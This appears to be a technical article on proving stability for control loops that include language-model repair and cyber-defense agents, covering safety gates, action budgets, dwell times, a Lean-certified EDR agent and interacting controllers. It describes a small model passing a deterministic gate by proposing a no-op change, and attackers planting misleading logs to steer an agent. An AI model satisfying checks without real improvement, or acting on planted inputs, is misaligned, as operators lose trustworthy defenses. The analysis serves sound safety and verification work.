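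The test used a benchmark ticket-booking system with 41 services, 11 kinds of fault and 12 kinds of repair. The researchers ran repairs in isolated copies of the system, recorded 8,320 decisions from 1,664 incidents, and held back 15% for the final test. A simulated operator of moderate skill generated the decisions used for training.

| Method | Incidents resolved | False repairs | Passed to a person |
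|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Language model without a gate | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Risk-constrained policy | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

The designers also compared methods that passed similar shares of decisions to people, which GuardedAct's evaluation did not do. When people handled about 34% of decisions, the designers' policy had a false repair rate of 11.4%, compared with 13.8% for the best alternative, so the gain isn't just due to human help.

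Even so, the policy exceeded its 10% limit on false repairs. With the limit set to 5%, the rate was 7.8%. The designers offer a bound on the rate but call it "not a formal guarantee", because it relies on the unverifiable assumption that the training data cover every situation the policy will encounter.

### Why a good score is not an invariance proof

A false-repair rate is an average over a set of incidents, but the barrier condition has to hold in every safe state, including rare ones where a mistake would do the most damage.

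A sandbox trial follows one possible future for a limited time. If 9.5 requests arrive per second at the retry queue from earlier, and a repair reduces its service rate from 10 per second to 9, the queue grows by one request every two seconds. A 60-second simulation ends with about 30 extra requests waiting, and the queue passes the danger point of roughly 75 about a minute and a half after the simulation ends. Recorded traffic also can't show how clients would react to a repair that never happened. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the sandbox misses some of the randomness of a live system, and that a repair aimed at the wrong service can pass if it looks harmless.

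Scoring actions one at a time can also miss their combined effect. If the agent requests six restarts separately, each removes only 5% of the shop's capacity and may look low-risk. The risk-constrained system calculates blast radius only from the target service and the map of dependencies between services, so a restart gets the same score when the shop is half idle as when five servers are already offline. The limit can vary with the state, but nothing ensures that it becomes strict enough. The barrier filter stops the sequence because $h$ accounts for the servers already offline.

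Fixed budgets come closer to a proof. *ARBITER* (2026), a gate for repairs in Kubernetes, caps how much a plan may change the number of replicas, processor allowance and memory, and how many pods it may evict. These caps don't depend on a learned estimate. But a cap of two servers per plan still lets ten plans remove 20 servers, unless something also limits the total. If the shop's gate instead counts every server that is offline or about to restart, and keeps the total at one or below, capacity stays at 1,900 or more. If load stays below that level, the limit is a barrier condition that holds for any agent, as long as no server fails on its own.

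## Putting a language-model agent in the loop

A cap on offline servers holds for a language-model agent as it does for any other controller, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent's repairs ever bring the system back to normal. Proving recovery requires a description of how the agent behaves. This is hard to give when the agent may take a minute to answer and may answer the same question differently the next time, so designers usually give the model less to do.

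### A slow supervisor over a fast controller

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey designs of this kind. In their template, a conventional controller with a proof of stability makes the fast decisions. The language model runs only every few seconds or minutes and changes the controller's settings $\theta$, such as its target, its limits or its gain. The settings then stay fixed until the next answer arrives, so between the model's answers at times $t_k$ and $t_{k+1}$ the action is

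$$u(t) = \pi\big(x(t);\,\theta(t_k)\big).$$

Du and Chan treat the model like an unreliable network link, which control engineers have studied for decades. The model's response time is a delay, and a call that fails or times out is a lost message, after which the controller keeps its old settings. A wrong answer is a disturbance $\delta$, the difference between the model's setting and the ideal one. If the controller's action changes by at most $L$ per unit change in its settings, the wrong answer shifts the action by at most $L|\delta|$.

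Du and Chan's main claim is that the state ends up within some distance of its target if two conditions hold. The loop with ideal settings must be input-to-state stable, so that bounded disturbances cause only bounded deviations, and the model's errors must be bounded, at least with high probability. The distance grows with the size of the errors and the time between calls. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", because each design has to supply its own assumptions about the controller, the errors and the timing. They consider the lack of Lyapunov-based proofs for such loops the main theoretical gap in the field.

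For the shop, the missing proof is short. Suppose the model sets a capacity target every five minutes, and every 15 seconds the autoscaler closes 80% of the gap between actual capacity and the target. Let $x$ be the difference between actual and ideal capacity and $\delta$ the error in the target. If the ideal moves by at most 4 units per step, then

$$x(k+1) = 0.2\,x(k) + 0.8\,\delta(k) + d(k), \quad |d(k)| \le 4, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |x(k)| \le 0.2^k\,|x(0)| + \max|\delta| + 5.$$

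Suppose each target is within 100 units of the ideal when the model reads its measurements. The target takes two steps to arrive and stays in force for 20, so it is up to 22 steps old when the next one replaces it. By then the ideal may have moved another 88 units. Capacity therefore eventually stays within 100 + 88 + 5 = 193 units of the ideal. If a call fails, the old target stays in force for another 20 steps and the bound rises to 273, so slow and failed calls can matter as much here as wrong answers.

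Security software already uses the split between fast and slow decisions. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which fixed rules respond quickly to known kinds of attack, partly because raw logs arrive faster than current language models can process them. A language model looks for patterns across sources over a longer time and responds to threats that the rules don't cover.

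Keeping the old settings after a failed call is reasonable for a capacity target, but less so during an attack. Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), in *PocketAgents*, let language-model agents act only through reports in a fixed format, which a program checks before acting on them. They ran 18 trials against an attack modeled on the DarkSide ransomware group's methods. In 13, the agent produced a valid order to block network traffic and contained the attack. In four, the report failed the format check, and in one the agent submitted a valid report that called for no action. In Du and Chan's terms, the four failed reports were lost messages, a loss rate of 22%, and keeping the old settings in those trials meant having no defense.

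### When an error has no size

The bound for the shop requires a limit on $|\delta|$. Du and Chan assume only that large errors are improbable, and they allow distributions in which very large errors aren't especially rare. If the model answers every five minutes and 1% of its answers are off by more than 100 units, it makes about three such errors a day, and the assumption doesn't limit their size. The errors may also come in runs. A misleading log entry can cause an error at every call until someone removes it, and an attacker can plant one.

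When the output is a number, the autoscaler can bound $\delta$ by refusing any target outside a fixed range, such as 1,000 to 2,500 units. If the ideal is 1,500, no target within that range can make $\delta$ exceed 1,000 in size. A line of ordinary code enforces the range, so the bound needs no assumption about the language model. A narrower range gives a tighter bound but leaves the model less room to respond to a surge.

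Many repair agents, however, choose actions directly instead of setting numbers. Du and Chan put such systems in a separate class with only weak or empirical guarantees. The template fits some of these actions worse than others.

A restart fits the model of a brief, bounded disturbance fairly well if something limits how many servers can restart at once. Restarting one server removes a known amount of capacity for a few steps, and then the capacity returns.

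Deletion doesn't fit the guarantee. The commands to delete a test database and to delete the orders database may differ by one word, but their consequences are very different. You could number the available actions and set the difference between neighboring ones to 1. The controller would then have a finite $L$, as any rule on a finite list does, but $L$ would have to reflect the damage from the worst action, so the bound on harm would just be the worst possible harm. Input-to-state stability also requires deviations to fade after the disturbance stops, but deleted orders don't reappear when the agent stops deleting. With hourly backups the shop can restore the database, but it loses up to an hour of orders. An operator who wants the guarantee has to either prevent the agent from deleting data or include a working restore procedure in the plant and accept that loss.

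An agent that can reconfigure the autoscaler can change the controller that the proof covers. For example, setting the autoscaler's gain to 2.5 makes the inner loop unstable. Limiting the gain to between 0.1 and 1.9 keeps the loop stable however often the agent changes it, but only because the shortfall is a single number. When a loop tracks two numbers, switching between settings that are each stable on their own can make it unstable.

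### Two good repairs that fail together

Suppose the shop has two groups of servers with backlogs $x_1$ and $x_2$. Repair $A$ helps the second group by moving half of its backlog to the first group at each step. Clients resend the requests that move, so each one turns into four. Meanwhile the first group clears half of its own backlog. Repair $B$ does the same in the opposite direction:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

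Either repair works if the agent applies it every time. Starting from backlogs of 0 and 100, repair $A$ gives 200 and 50, then 200 and 25, 150 and 12.5, 100 and 6.25, and so on toward zero. The total backlog rises from 100 to 250 before it starts to fall.

Now suppose the agent reconsiders at every step and helps whichever group has the longer backlog:

| Step | Group 1 | Group 2 | Next repair |
|---|---|---|---|
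| 0 | 0 | 100 | $A$ |
| 1 | 200 | 50 | $B$ |
| 2 | 100 | 425 | $A$ |
| 3 | 900 | 212.5 | $B$ |
| 4 | 450 | 1,906 | $A$ |

Every choice looks sensible given the backlogs at the time, and the shop collapses. Two steps multiply the backlogs by

$$BA = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 1 \\ 1 & 4.25 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose larger eigenvalue is $(4.5 + \sqrt{20})/2 \approx 4.49$. In the worst direction, the backlog therefore grows about 4.49-fold every two steps, and the agent's rule leads it in that direction.

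If the agent keeps each repair for $m$ steps before switching, a full cycle takes $2m$ steps and multiplies the worst direction by the following factors:

| Steps per repair, $m$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per cycle | 4.49 | 4.12 | 2.28 | 1.008 | 0.39 |

The backlogs shrink as long as the agent stays with each repair for at least five steps; four are slightly too few. The schedule needn't be regular, because any stay of five steps or more shortens the vector $(x_1, x_2)$ by at least 37%.

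This is the dwell time that stopped the shop's restart rule from firing continuously, and there is a general way to calculate it. Give each repair its own Lyapunov function, in this case

$$V_A = \sqrt{x_1^2 + 64\,x_2^2}, \qquad V_B = \sqrt{64\,x_1^2 + x_2^2}.$$

While repair $A$ runs, $V_A$ falls by at least 35% per step, and $V_B$ does the same under repair $B$. Switching repairs also means switching functions in the proof, and the new function's value may be up to eight times the old one's. If each repair runs for at least five steps, at most $0.65^5 \approx 0.116$ of the value remains before the switch, and at most $8 \times 0.116 \approx 0.93$ after it. The value just after each switch is therefore at least 7% lower than just after the previous one.

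An agent that abandons a repair as soon as the metrics get worse behaves like the one in the example. But a minimum wait helps only if the repair would eventually have worked. If a restart can't fix the fault, five more steps of restarting prolong the outage.

### How much an agent may change

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, extend this kind of analysis to agents that change other parts of the loop as well. They define agency as the authority to change parts of the control system while it runs, and distinguish five levels, each of which includes the ones below it. The shop examples are illustrations:

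| Level | What the agent may change | Example in the shop | Added condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A fixed autoscaling formula | The loop itself is stable |
| 2 | Its settings and memory | Adjusts the gain | Adjust slowly |
| 3 | Which prepared strategy or tool to use | Goes from adding servers to limiting traffic | Wait between switches |
| 4 | How the components connect | Inserts a forecasting step before the autoscaler | Rebuild rarely |
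| 5 | The goal and the design | Replaces "fast responses" with "low cost" | All the changes together stay within one budget |

An agent that picks repairs from a fixed list is at level 3. Eslami and Yu's first theorem covers such an agent when it also adjusts its settings. Let $\gamma$ be the rate at which the Lyapunov function falls while the settings stay fixed, $\rho$ the fastest rate at which the settings may change, $L_\theta$ the effect of such changes on the function, and $\nu$ the largest factor by which the function can rise at a switch. The state converges exponentially if $\gamma > L_\theta\rho$ and the average time between switches is more than

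$$\frac{\ln \nu}{\gamma - L_\theta\,\rho}.$$

The proof repeats the backlog calculation in continuous time. Over a time $T$ with $N$ switches, the function is multiplied by at most $\nu^N e^{-(\gamma - L_\theta\rho)T}$, which goes to zero if the switches are far enough apart. An agent that adjusts its settings faster therefore has to switch strategies less often.

Because the condition limits only the average, it allows an occasional quick switch, for example when a repair is clearly doing harm. But each extra switch could still raise the Lyapunov function, eightfold in the backlog example.

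For all five levels together, Eslami and Yu derive a "stability budget", in which the costs of everything the agent does must add up to less than $\gamma$:

$$C_{\text{settings}} + C_{\text{goals}} + C_{\text{delay}} + \frac{\ln\nu_{\text{switch}}}{T_{\text{switch}}} + \frac{\ln\nu_{\text{rebuild}}}{T_{\text{rebuild}}} \;<\; \gamma.$$

The first three penalties grow with how fast the agent adjusts its settings, how fast it changes its goals, and the total delay. The last two come from switching strategies and reconnecting components, and they shrink as the average times between such changes, $T_{\text{switch}}$ and $T_{\text{rebuild}}$, get longer. Moving to a model that reasons longer before answering increases the delay, so a team may have to make the agent switch strategies less often to compensate.

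The theorem behind this budget is flawed as printed. It requires the Lyapunov function to be positive whenever the agent's settings are nonzero, but also to shrink toward zero while those settings stay fixed. Both conditions can hold only if the settings are already zero. The conflict disappears if the function measures only the plant and the agent's memory, and the same proof then shows that both converge.

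The numbers in the simulation are also unreliable. Eslami and Yu estimate $\gamma = 0.609$ and $\nu = 2.2$ for a system with two variables and two stable modes, which gives a minimum average of 1.30 seconds between switches. They put the observed limit near 1.2 seconds in the text but near 1.35 in a figure caption. If 1.35 is right, the formula certifies some unstable loops, which a valid certificate can't do. The likely cause is that $\gamma$ comes from one mode's matrix alone, while the simulated equation also contains a delayed term. When that term is included and the delay is zero, the mode recovers so slowly that $\gamma$ can be at most about 0.20. These constants therefore don't certify the simulated loop, though the first theorem is unaffected.

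Nobody has comparable constants for a language-model agent, and Eslami and Yu acknowledge that they may be hard to establish. They suggest enforcing the wait by letting the agent switch only when the other strategy is better by a set margin. If the difference between two strategies' scores changes by at most 10 points a minute, and a switch requires it to go from +20 to −20, at least four minutes pass between switches. But a language model's scores can jump from one call to the next, so a plain timer is safer.

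The theorems also assume that every strategy, if the agent kept to it, would bring the system back to the same target. The repairs an agent chooses during an incident often wouldn't, because it is still working out what is wrong. Changing the goal from six servers to eight moves the target, so even the level-5 result doesn't cover it.

### A cyber-defense agent with a Lean proof

A more complete attempt comes from computer security. Companies run *endpoint detection and response* (EDR) software, which monitors each computer for signs of an attack and can block suspicious actions. Someone has to choose which of its many rules to turn on, because strict rules also interrupt legitimate work. In *Stable Agentic Control* (Prinos, Brush and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent makes this choice with the help of deterministic programs, which the paper calls tools.

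The tools work on an *attack graph*, a map of the steps an intruder could take from one computer or account to the next. One tool calculates the attacker's best response in a *Stackelberg game*, in which the defender moves first and the attacker then picks the most profitable route. The attacker's expected payoff is the *game value*, which the defender wants to lower. Suppose the attacker has two routes to a payoff of 1, with success rates of 90% and 80%, and each of two policies halves the success rate of one route. The first policy alone lowers the 90% route to 45%, so the attacker takes the 80% route and the game value is 0.8. With both policies, the routes succeed 45% and 40% of the time, so the game value is 0.45. Another tool updates the defender's beliefs as new sensor data arrive.

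The agent can only select from a finite catalog of actions, and the software enforces this limit where the tools produce their output. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) adapts the same design to Microsoft's EDR product, with a catalog of 26 policies. Most can be set to block an action, only log it, or stay off. Each change uses an amount of the round's budget that reflects the work of introducing it safely, and the budget lets the agent turn on blocking for at most two policies that were off. A deterministic gate then checks that the proposal is within budget, contains only catalog policies, and doesn't raise the game value. If the proposal fails, the gate deploys the next-best option that passes, or nothing if none does.

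*Stable Agentic Control* uses a composite Lyapunov function as its certificate, which in the later version gives equal weight to the game value and the defender's confidence. Lean checked the proof, which contains no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step. The certificate shows that the defender's actions can steer the system, that the defender can infer the system's state from uneven sensor data, and that the loop is input-to-state stable when an intelligent attacker causes the disturbances. Two corollaries extend the result to any controller and any attacker that choose from their respective catalogs.

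The paper also tests these claims on 282 attack graphs from real companies, where they held with a margin. With Claude Sonnet 4, the agent reached a game value 59% lower than a deterministic greedy rule did. All 40 runs, across four settings for the model's randomness, ended at the same value. In 40 more runs, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 settled at worse game values but stayed within the catalog in every run.

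### What the certificate says about the model

Like a safety filter's proof, the certificate covers every controller that picks from the catalog, including one that picks at random. It therefore can't show that a language model makes good choices or is worth using at all.

Convergence guarantees little in this setting. On a fixed attack graph, a finite catalog allows only finitely many game values. If the gate never lets the value rise, the value must eventually stop changing, but not necessarily at a low one. Haiku's runs stopped at worse values than Sonnet's. In one of Prinos and Brush's trials, Foundation-Sec-8B, a small security model from Cisco, proposed only to turn off a protection that was already off. The change cost nothing and couldn't help the attacker, so it met all the gate's conditions, and the trial ended with no protection added.

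The case for the model therefore rests on the 59% improvement, which depends on the greedy baseline. Greedy rules do badly when policies help only in combination. If both routes in the example succeeded 90% of the time, neither policy alone would lower the game value, and a rule that requires an immediate gain would stop at 0.9 instead of reaching 0.45. A better baseline would be a search over all combinations. With 26 policies and at most two new ones set to block per round, the first round has only about 350 options, so a program could try them all.

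### What it says about the live network

Horizon3, the company where Prinos and Brush work, makes much larger claims. In *Horizon3 Announces Breakthrough Research Making Autonomous AI Cyber Defense Safe to Deploy* (2026), it reports that every policy change improved the defense on all the attack graphs, "with no risk of regression", and its chief executive calls the system "provably stable for live production environments". In a shorter page, *Autonomous AI Cyber Defense You Can Trust in Production*, the company claims more carefully that defenses improve in normal operation and stay "bounded under adversarial pressure".

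The proof applies to attack graphs. Even a graph built from a real company's network is a model, and it relies on estimates of how much each policy hinders an attacker. *Structured but Fragile* (2026), which uses similar games to test language models' security decisions, explicitly states that "optimal" means optimal under the specified graph and its assumed parameters.

Prinos and Brush's own experiments show how far a real network can depart from the model. They set up eight computers running Microsoft's EDR product and attacked them with NodeZero, Horizon3's automated penetration-testing software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Foundation-Sec-8B each configured the defenses in four trials. The table shows how many policies were blocking at the end of each trial, and what share of recorded attack events the defenses prevented before the first change and after the last:

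| Trial | Model | Policies blocking at the end | Prevented before | Prevented after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| 1 | Foundation-Sec-8B | 3 | 2.6% | 15.4% |
| 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 0% | 10.3% |
| 2 | Foundation-Sec-8B | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| 3 | Foundation-Sec-8B | 3 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 3.2% | 2.2% |
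| 4 | Foundation-Sec-8B | 0 | 3.2% | 3.8% |

The gate was supposed to rule out any change that made the attacker better off, but the share of prevented events fell in three trials. It rose in three others, including the one in which the agent added no protection. A falling game value in the model is therefore poor evidence of a safer network. The policies may still have been useful, because NodeZero takes different routes from run to run and the share of prevented events isn't the same as the attacker's payoff.

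One policy, meant to stop the theft of passwords from memory, reacted mostly to ordinary Windows activity. Microsoft's logs record such events only once an hour for each process, so the policy may have stopped more attacks than the data show. An agent that learns from these logs can't tell whether a policy failed or its successes went unrecorded.

An attacker can make this worse by falsifying the data. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of learned controllers in mobile phone networks, points out that run-time safety guarantees depend on an assumption that usually goes unchecked, roughly that the measurements the attacker can't touch are enough to work out the quantity that matters for safety. If the attacker can corrupt only handset readings, and the network's own readings are sufficient, the safety check can ignore the handsets. An EDR agent similarly needs some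 measurements from outside the computers that an intruder may control. Prinos and Brush could compare Microsoft's logs with NodeZero's own record of the attack, but defenders don't have such a record in a real intrusion.

The lab differed from the model most in having a second controller. Microsoft's product includes its own automated response system, which the agents couldn't configure and whose decisions nobody outside Microsoft can inspect. After the agents' changes, this system accounted for 4,707 of the 4,758 blocks in the logs, and the agents' chosen policies accounted for the other 51. Its behavior also changed during the experiments. In two test attacks two days apart, with no policies deployed either time, its blocks rose from 111 to 991.

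## Several automatic controllers acting on one system

Microsoft's response system was a second controller that the agents' certificate didn't cover. Most live systems have several controllers, often built by different teams: an autoscaler, a load balancer, a program that replaces dead machines and perhaps a repair agent. Proving that each is stable alone doesn't prove that they are stable together.

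Suppose the shop's autoscaler orders 1.2 times any capacity shortfall, and a repair agent reading the same measurements does the same. Either one alone turns a shortfall of 100 into a surplus of 20, then a shortfall of 4. Together they order 2.4 times the shortfall, which is above the stability limit of 2, so the swings grow. Each controller's stability proof is correct, but it assumes that nothing else orders servers.

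Input-to-state stability offers only limited help when two controllers act on one system. It allows for disturbances, and each controller's actions are a disturbance to the other. But its bound on the deviation grows with the disturbance, and here the disturbance also grows with the deviation.

O-RAN, an open design for mobile radio networks, lets operators run independently developed control apps that may change the same settings for different purposes. Belter and Głąbowski (2026) report in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* that the existing safeguards are mostly fixed rules, which may block one app's action or undo a change after performance has dropped. In their review, they found no unified way to assure different loops that depend on the same changing network.

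### The small-gain theorem

Suppose the shop's web servers and its database have separate autoscalers, each of which halves its own shortfall at every step. When the database is short of capacity, web servers hold requests open for longer and need more capacity themselves. When the web servers are short, customers reload pages, which adds queries to the database. With $x_1$ for the web shortfall, $x_2$ for the database shortfall and $d_1, d_2$ for new demand,

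$$x_1(k+1) = 0.5\,x_1(k) + 0.4\,x_2(k) + d_1(k), \qquad x_2(k+1) = 0.5\,x_2(k) + 0.55\,x_1(k) + d_2(k).$$

If the database shortfall stayed at 100, the web shortfall would settle at 80, so the web loop has a *gain* of 0.8. The database loop has a gain of 1.1, because a constant web shortfall of 100 would lead to a database shortfall of 110. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the largest shortfalls that new demand alone could sustain. In the long run,

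$$|x_1| \le 0.8\,|x_2| + b_1, \qquad |x_2| \le 1.1\,|x_1| + b_2.$$

Putting the second inequality into the first gives

$$|x_1| \le 0.88\,|x_1| + b_1 + 0.8\,b_2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |x_1| \le \frac{b_1 + 0.8\,b_2}{0.12}.$$

(A full proof first shows that both shortfalls stay finite.) This is the *small-gain theorem*. If two loops are input-to-state stable and the product of their gains is less than 1, the combined loop is also input-to-state stable. In 1966, George Zames proved the original version for a related definition of stability.

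A loop can pass this test and still perform badly. Suppose new demand adds at most 2 units per step to each tier's shortfall. If the tiers were separate, each shortfall would eventually stay within 4 units. When the tiers are connected, the shortfalls can reach 60 and 70 units. Recovery also slows, with the shortfalls halving about every 22 steps instead of every step.

Now suppose retries raise the 0.55 to 0.65. The database loop's gain becomes 1.3, and the product is 1.04. The substitution gives $|x_1| \le 1.04\,|x_1| + b_1 + 0.8\,b_2$, which holds for any $x_1$, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The combined loop is unstable here, and the shortfalls grow by about 1% per step. Suppose instead that an overloaded web tier protects the database by passing on fewer requests, so that the 0.65 becomes −0.65. The gains are still 0.8 and 1.3, because a gain measures only the size of an effect,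 but this loop is stable, and its swings shrink by about 29% per step. *Small gain theorems for large scale systems* (2009) notes that most results of this type give only sufficient conditions.

The theorem also needs both loops to be input-to-state stable, which is more than being stable alone. Mironchenko (2024), in *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory*, gives the example

$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + x_2\,x_1^2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_2.$$

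Each state returns to zero from any starting value if the other is held at zero, and $x_2$ doesn't respond to $x_1$ at all. But if both start at 2, $x_1$ reaches infinity after about 0.35 units of time, while $x_2$ is still decaying. A brief disturbance from one controller can therefore make another loop diverge, even if that loop has a valid proof of global asymptotic stability.

### Cycles of destabilizing actions

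Small-gain calculations need a number for each influence, and a command such as "put this server to sleep" is hard to quantify. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh and colleagues ask the simpler question of whether one component's action can leave another component further from its good states, or no closer to them.

One approach gives each component a *potential function*, which is zero in the component's good states and positive in all others, and which the component's own actions never increase. For a server, it might be the number of waiting requests beyond what the server can handle in one step. A Lyapunov function is similar, but it falls at every step of the whole closed loop, which proves recovery by itself. A potential function may stay level under the component's own actions, and other components may raise it, so proving recovery also requires assumptions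 about the component's surroundings.

A component is *stabilizing* if its potential reaches zero and stays there as long as its surroundings behave well. A set of stabilizing components is *compatible* if each one's potential can reach zero once the potentials of the components that influence it have done so and the outside world behaves well. An action is *destabilizing* if, in some state, it can raise another component's potential from zero or fail to lower a positive one, even though the outside world behaves well.

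A *metastable fault* is a cycle of components in which each destabilizes the next. In the retry queue, for example, clients' retries lengthen the server's queue, and a server busy with old retries sends answers that no longer help any client.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that compatible, stabilizing components can have a metastable failure only if their destabilizing actions form a cycle. Without a cycle, at least one component receives no destabilizing actions from the others, so its potential falls to zero and stays there. It then counts as part of the well-behaved surroundings of the remaining components, and the same argument applies to them until every potential is zero.

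The proof assumes that a potential that keeps falling will reach zero. This is true of counts such as requests or servers, which fall by at least one each time, but a potential that halves at every step never reaches zero. Lyapunov's proof uses continuity to handle this case, and discrete repair actions usually lack continuity.

The converse of the theorem is false, because a system with a cycle can still recover. The web servers and the database influence each other in a cycle, but they recover with gains of 0.8 and 1.1. Whether a cycle leads to a failure depends on the order and timing of the actions, which Farahbakhsh and colleagues call scheduling. The cycle test flags more systems than the small-gain test, but it needs only yes-or-no answers about pairs of components, which a model checker can supply automatically. The cycle test misses influences that nobody put in the model, such as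 a load balancer that affects another program only by heating a processor.

### A cluster that put its own workers to sleep

Farahbakhsh and colleagues apply their method to an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A program called the cluster manager tried to keep a minimum number of servers, or workers, active. Active workers sent it regular messages called heartbeats. If a worker's heartbeats stopped for a set time, the manager told that worker to sleep and told an idle one to wake up. The incident went as follows:

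1. Several workers crashed. The others took over their load and became overloaded.
2. The manager noticed the missing heartbeats and sent wake-up commands to idle workers. Waking up is slow, because it can involve setting up virtual machines.
3. The overloaded workers began to miss heartbeats too, probably because serving requests left no processor time for sending them. The manager put them to sleep, which takes almost no time.
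4. When the replacements became active, the old workers were already asleep. The replacements were overloaded in turn, missed heartbeats, and went to sleep.

The number of active workers kept oscillating even after the crashed ones had recovered. Lost packets and queueing delays did not contribute, and there was no obvious cause in the workers' code or the manager's.

An example shows why this doesn't stop by itself. Suppose the cluster needs ten active workers, heartbeats time out after 10 seconds, and waking a worker takes 30 seconds. Each of the ten positions then has an active worker for 10 seconds out of every 40. If the positions are out of step, only two or three workers are active on average, and all of them are overloaded. The cycle would end if all ten replacements happened to wake within 10 seconds of each other, because all ten would then be active before the first timed out.

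In the theorem's terms, the workers' potential is the number of additional active workers needed to avoid overload. The manager's potential is the shortage of active workers according to its own records. A missed heartbeat raises the manager's potential and a sleep command raises the workers', so the two form a cycle. Each reaction is reasonable by itself, since a manager has to treat a silent worker as a possible crash.

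Farahbakhsh and colleagues simulated a cluster of 40 workers under the faulty manager in Nyx, a small modeling language they created. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, for 100 simulated seconds each, and the software plotted an arrow from each combination of the two potentials to the average of the combinations that came next. Some arrows pointed toward zero and others away from it, which made the oscillation visible. Producing the plot took about three minutes, so a team could draw one before deployment. But the plot shows only what the model includes, and this model already included the slow wake-ups and the missed heartbeats.

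### A longer delay before sleep

The redesigned manager leaves the cycle in place and changes the timing. When a worker times out, the manager wakes an idle one but lets the silent worker keep running for a while before putting it to sleep. If no idle worker is available, the silent one stays active and the manager tries again later. The delay has to satisfy

$$\text{sleep delay} \;>\; \text{wake-up time} + \text{heartbeat timeout}.$$

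In the ten-worker example, the delay must exceed 40 seconds. The rule includes the heartbeat timeout because workers don't all time out at once. With a 35-second delay, a worker that times out at second 1 goes to sleep at second 36. The replacement for a worker that times out at second 10 isn't active until second 40, so the cluster could be short of workers again between seconds 36 and 40.

The proof has three parts. First, the manager's records always contain the required number of workers that are active, waking up or waiting for a replacement, so whenever the cluster is short of active workers, enough are on their way. Second, sleep commands take effect only after all pending wake-ups. Third, once enough workers are active, the overload ends, heartbeats resume and the manager issues no more sleep commands. Farahbakhsh and colleagues did not simulate the redesigned manager, so this proof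 is their only evidence that it works.

The first part of the protocol, as printed, has a gap. If a replacement crashes while waking up, the manager lists it as idle again but doesn't wake another. The records then contain nine workers instead of ten, and nothing corrects this. Waking another idle worker whenever a replacement fails to report would fix this.

If two workers crash 25 seconds apart, their replacements also become active about 25 seconds apart. This contradicts the second part's assumption that pending wake-ups never finish more than one heartbeat timeout apart, but recovery doesn't depend on that assumption. Once each of the ten positions has an active worker and crashes have stopped, a sleep delay longer than the wake-up time is enough to keep every position filled, because the old worker stays until the new one is ready.

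The other assumptions are about the cluster itself:

- Overload ends the moment enough workers are active. Real workers may have a backlog to clear first, as the retry queue did. They would keep missing heartbeats, and the manager would keep replacing them. The delay would still keep enough workers active, so this is a much milder problem than the original one.
- The required number of workers is enough to prevent overload. If demand outgrows it, the overload never ends, and something else has to raise the number.
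- Crashes eventually stop, and all crashed workers recover. Like Anvil's proofs, this one doesn't say how long a quiet period the cluster needs.
- Commands and confirmations arrive. Farahbakhsh and colleagues infer this from the incident, because the number of active workers could not have oscillated if the commands had been getting lost. An outage that also disrupts the network would break the assumption.
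- Wake-up time has a known limit. The designers have to estimate it from measurements, and it may rise when many machines start at once.

The delay also means that a worker that is silent because it is broken, not busy, may keep receiving requests for more than 40 seconds. The old manager would have removed it immediately. This may be acceptable for a game server, but it is less acceptable for a worker that is corrupting data.

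### When one of the controllers is learned

Someone can read a hand-written manager's few rules to see how it affects other components. For a learned controller, the cycle test has to treat every available action as possible in every state. The result then remains valid after retraining, but the test will probably find more cycles. To rule some of them out, the team has to restrict the available actions or verify the policy.

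The small-gain test requires a limit on the policy's gain that holds for disturbances of every relevant size, and measurements at one size can be misleading. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, simulated a platoon, a line of vehicles that follow each other closely, with some driven by a reinforcement-learning policy. They measured how much a variation in speed grew from one vehicle to the next. The largest growth factor was 1.001 when the disturbance had an amplitude of 4 meters per second, and 4.6 when the amplitude was 7 meters per second.

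Updating one controller can also break the combined guarantee. If retraining raises the gain of the database's autoscaler from 1.1 to 1.3, the combined guarantee no longer holds, even though the web team's proof is still valid. One solution is to give each team a fixed limit, such as 0.8 for the web loop and 1.1 for the database loop. Either team may then retrain its policy, provided it verifies that the new gain is within its limit. But the gain depends on the whole loop, including the plant. In the shop example, retries raised it to 1.3 without any change to the autoscaler, so the teams would also have to check their gains again when the workload changes. Each update also changes the Lyapunov function in the proof, so updates need a minimum time between them, as an agent's switches between repairs do.

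### Certificates built from parts

*Compositional certificates* put this idea into practice. Each component $i$ gets its own Lyapunov function $V_i$, which may depend on the neighbors' functions:

$$V_i\big(x_i(k+1)\big) \;\le\; \sum_j \gamma_{ij}\,V_j\big(x_j(k)\big) + \psi\,|d_i(k)|, \qquad \sum_j \gamma_{ij} \le 1 - \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The sums run over the component itself and the neighbors that affect it. Let $V$ be the largest of the $V_i$. None of the $V_i$ on the right is larger than $V$, so $V$ falls by at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ at each step, apart from the effect of disturbances. The resulting bound doesn't depend on the number of components.

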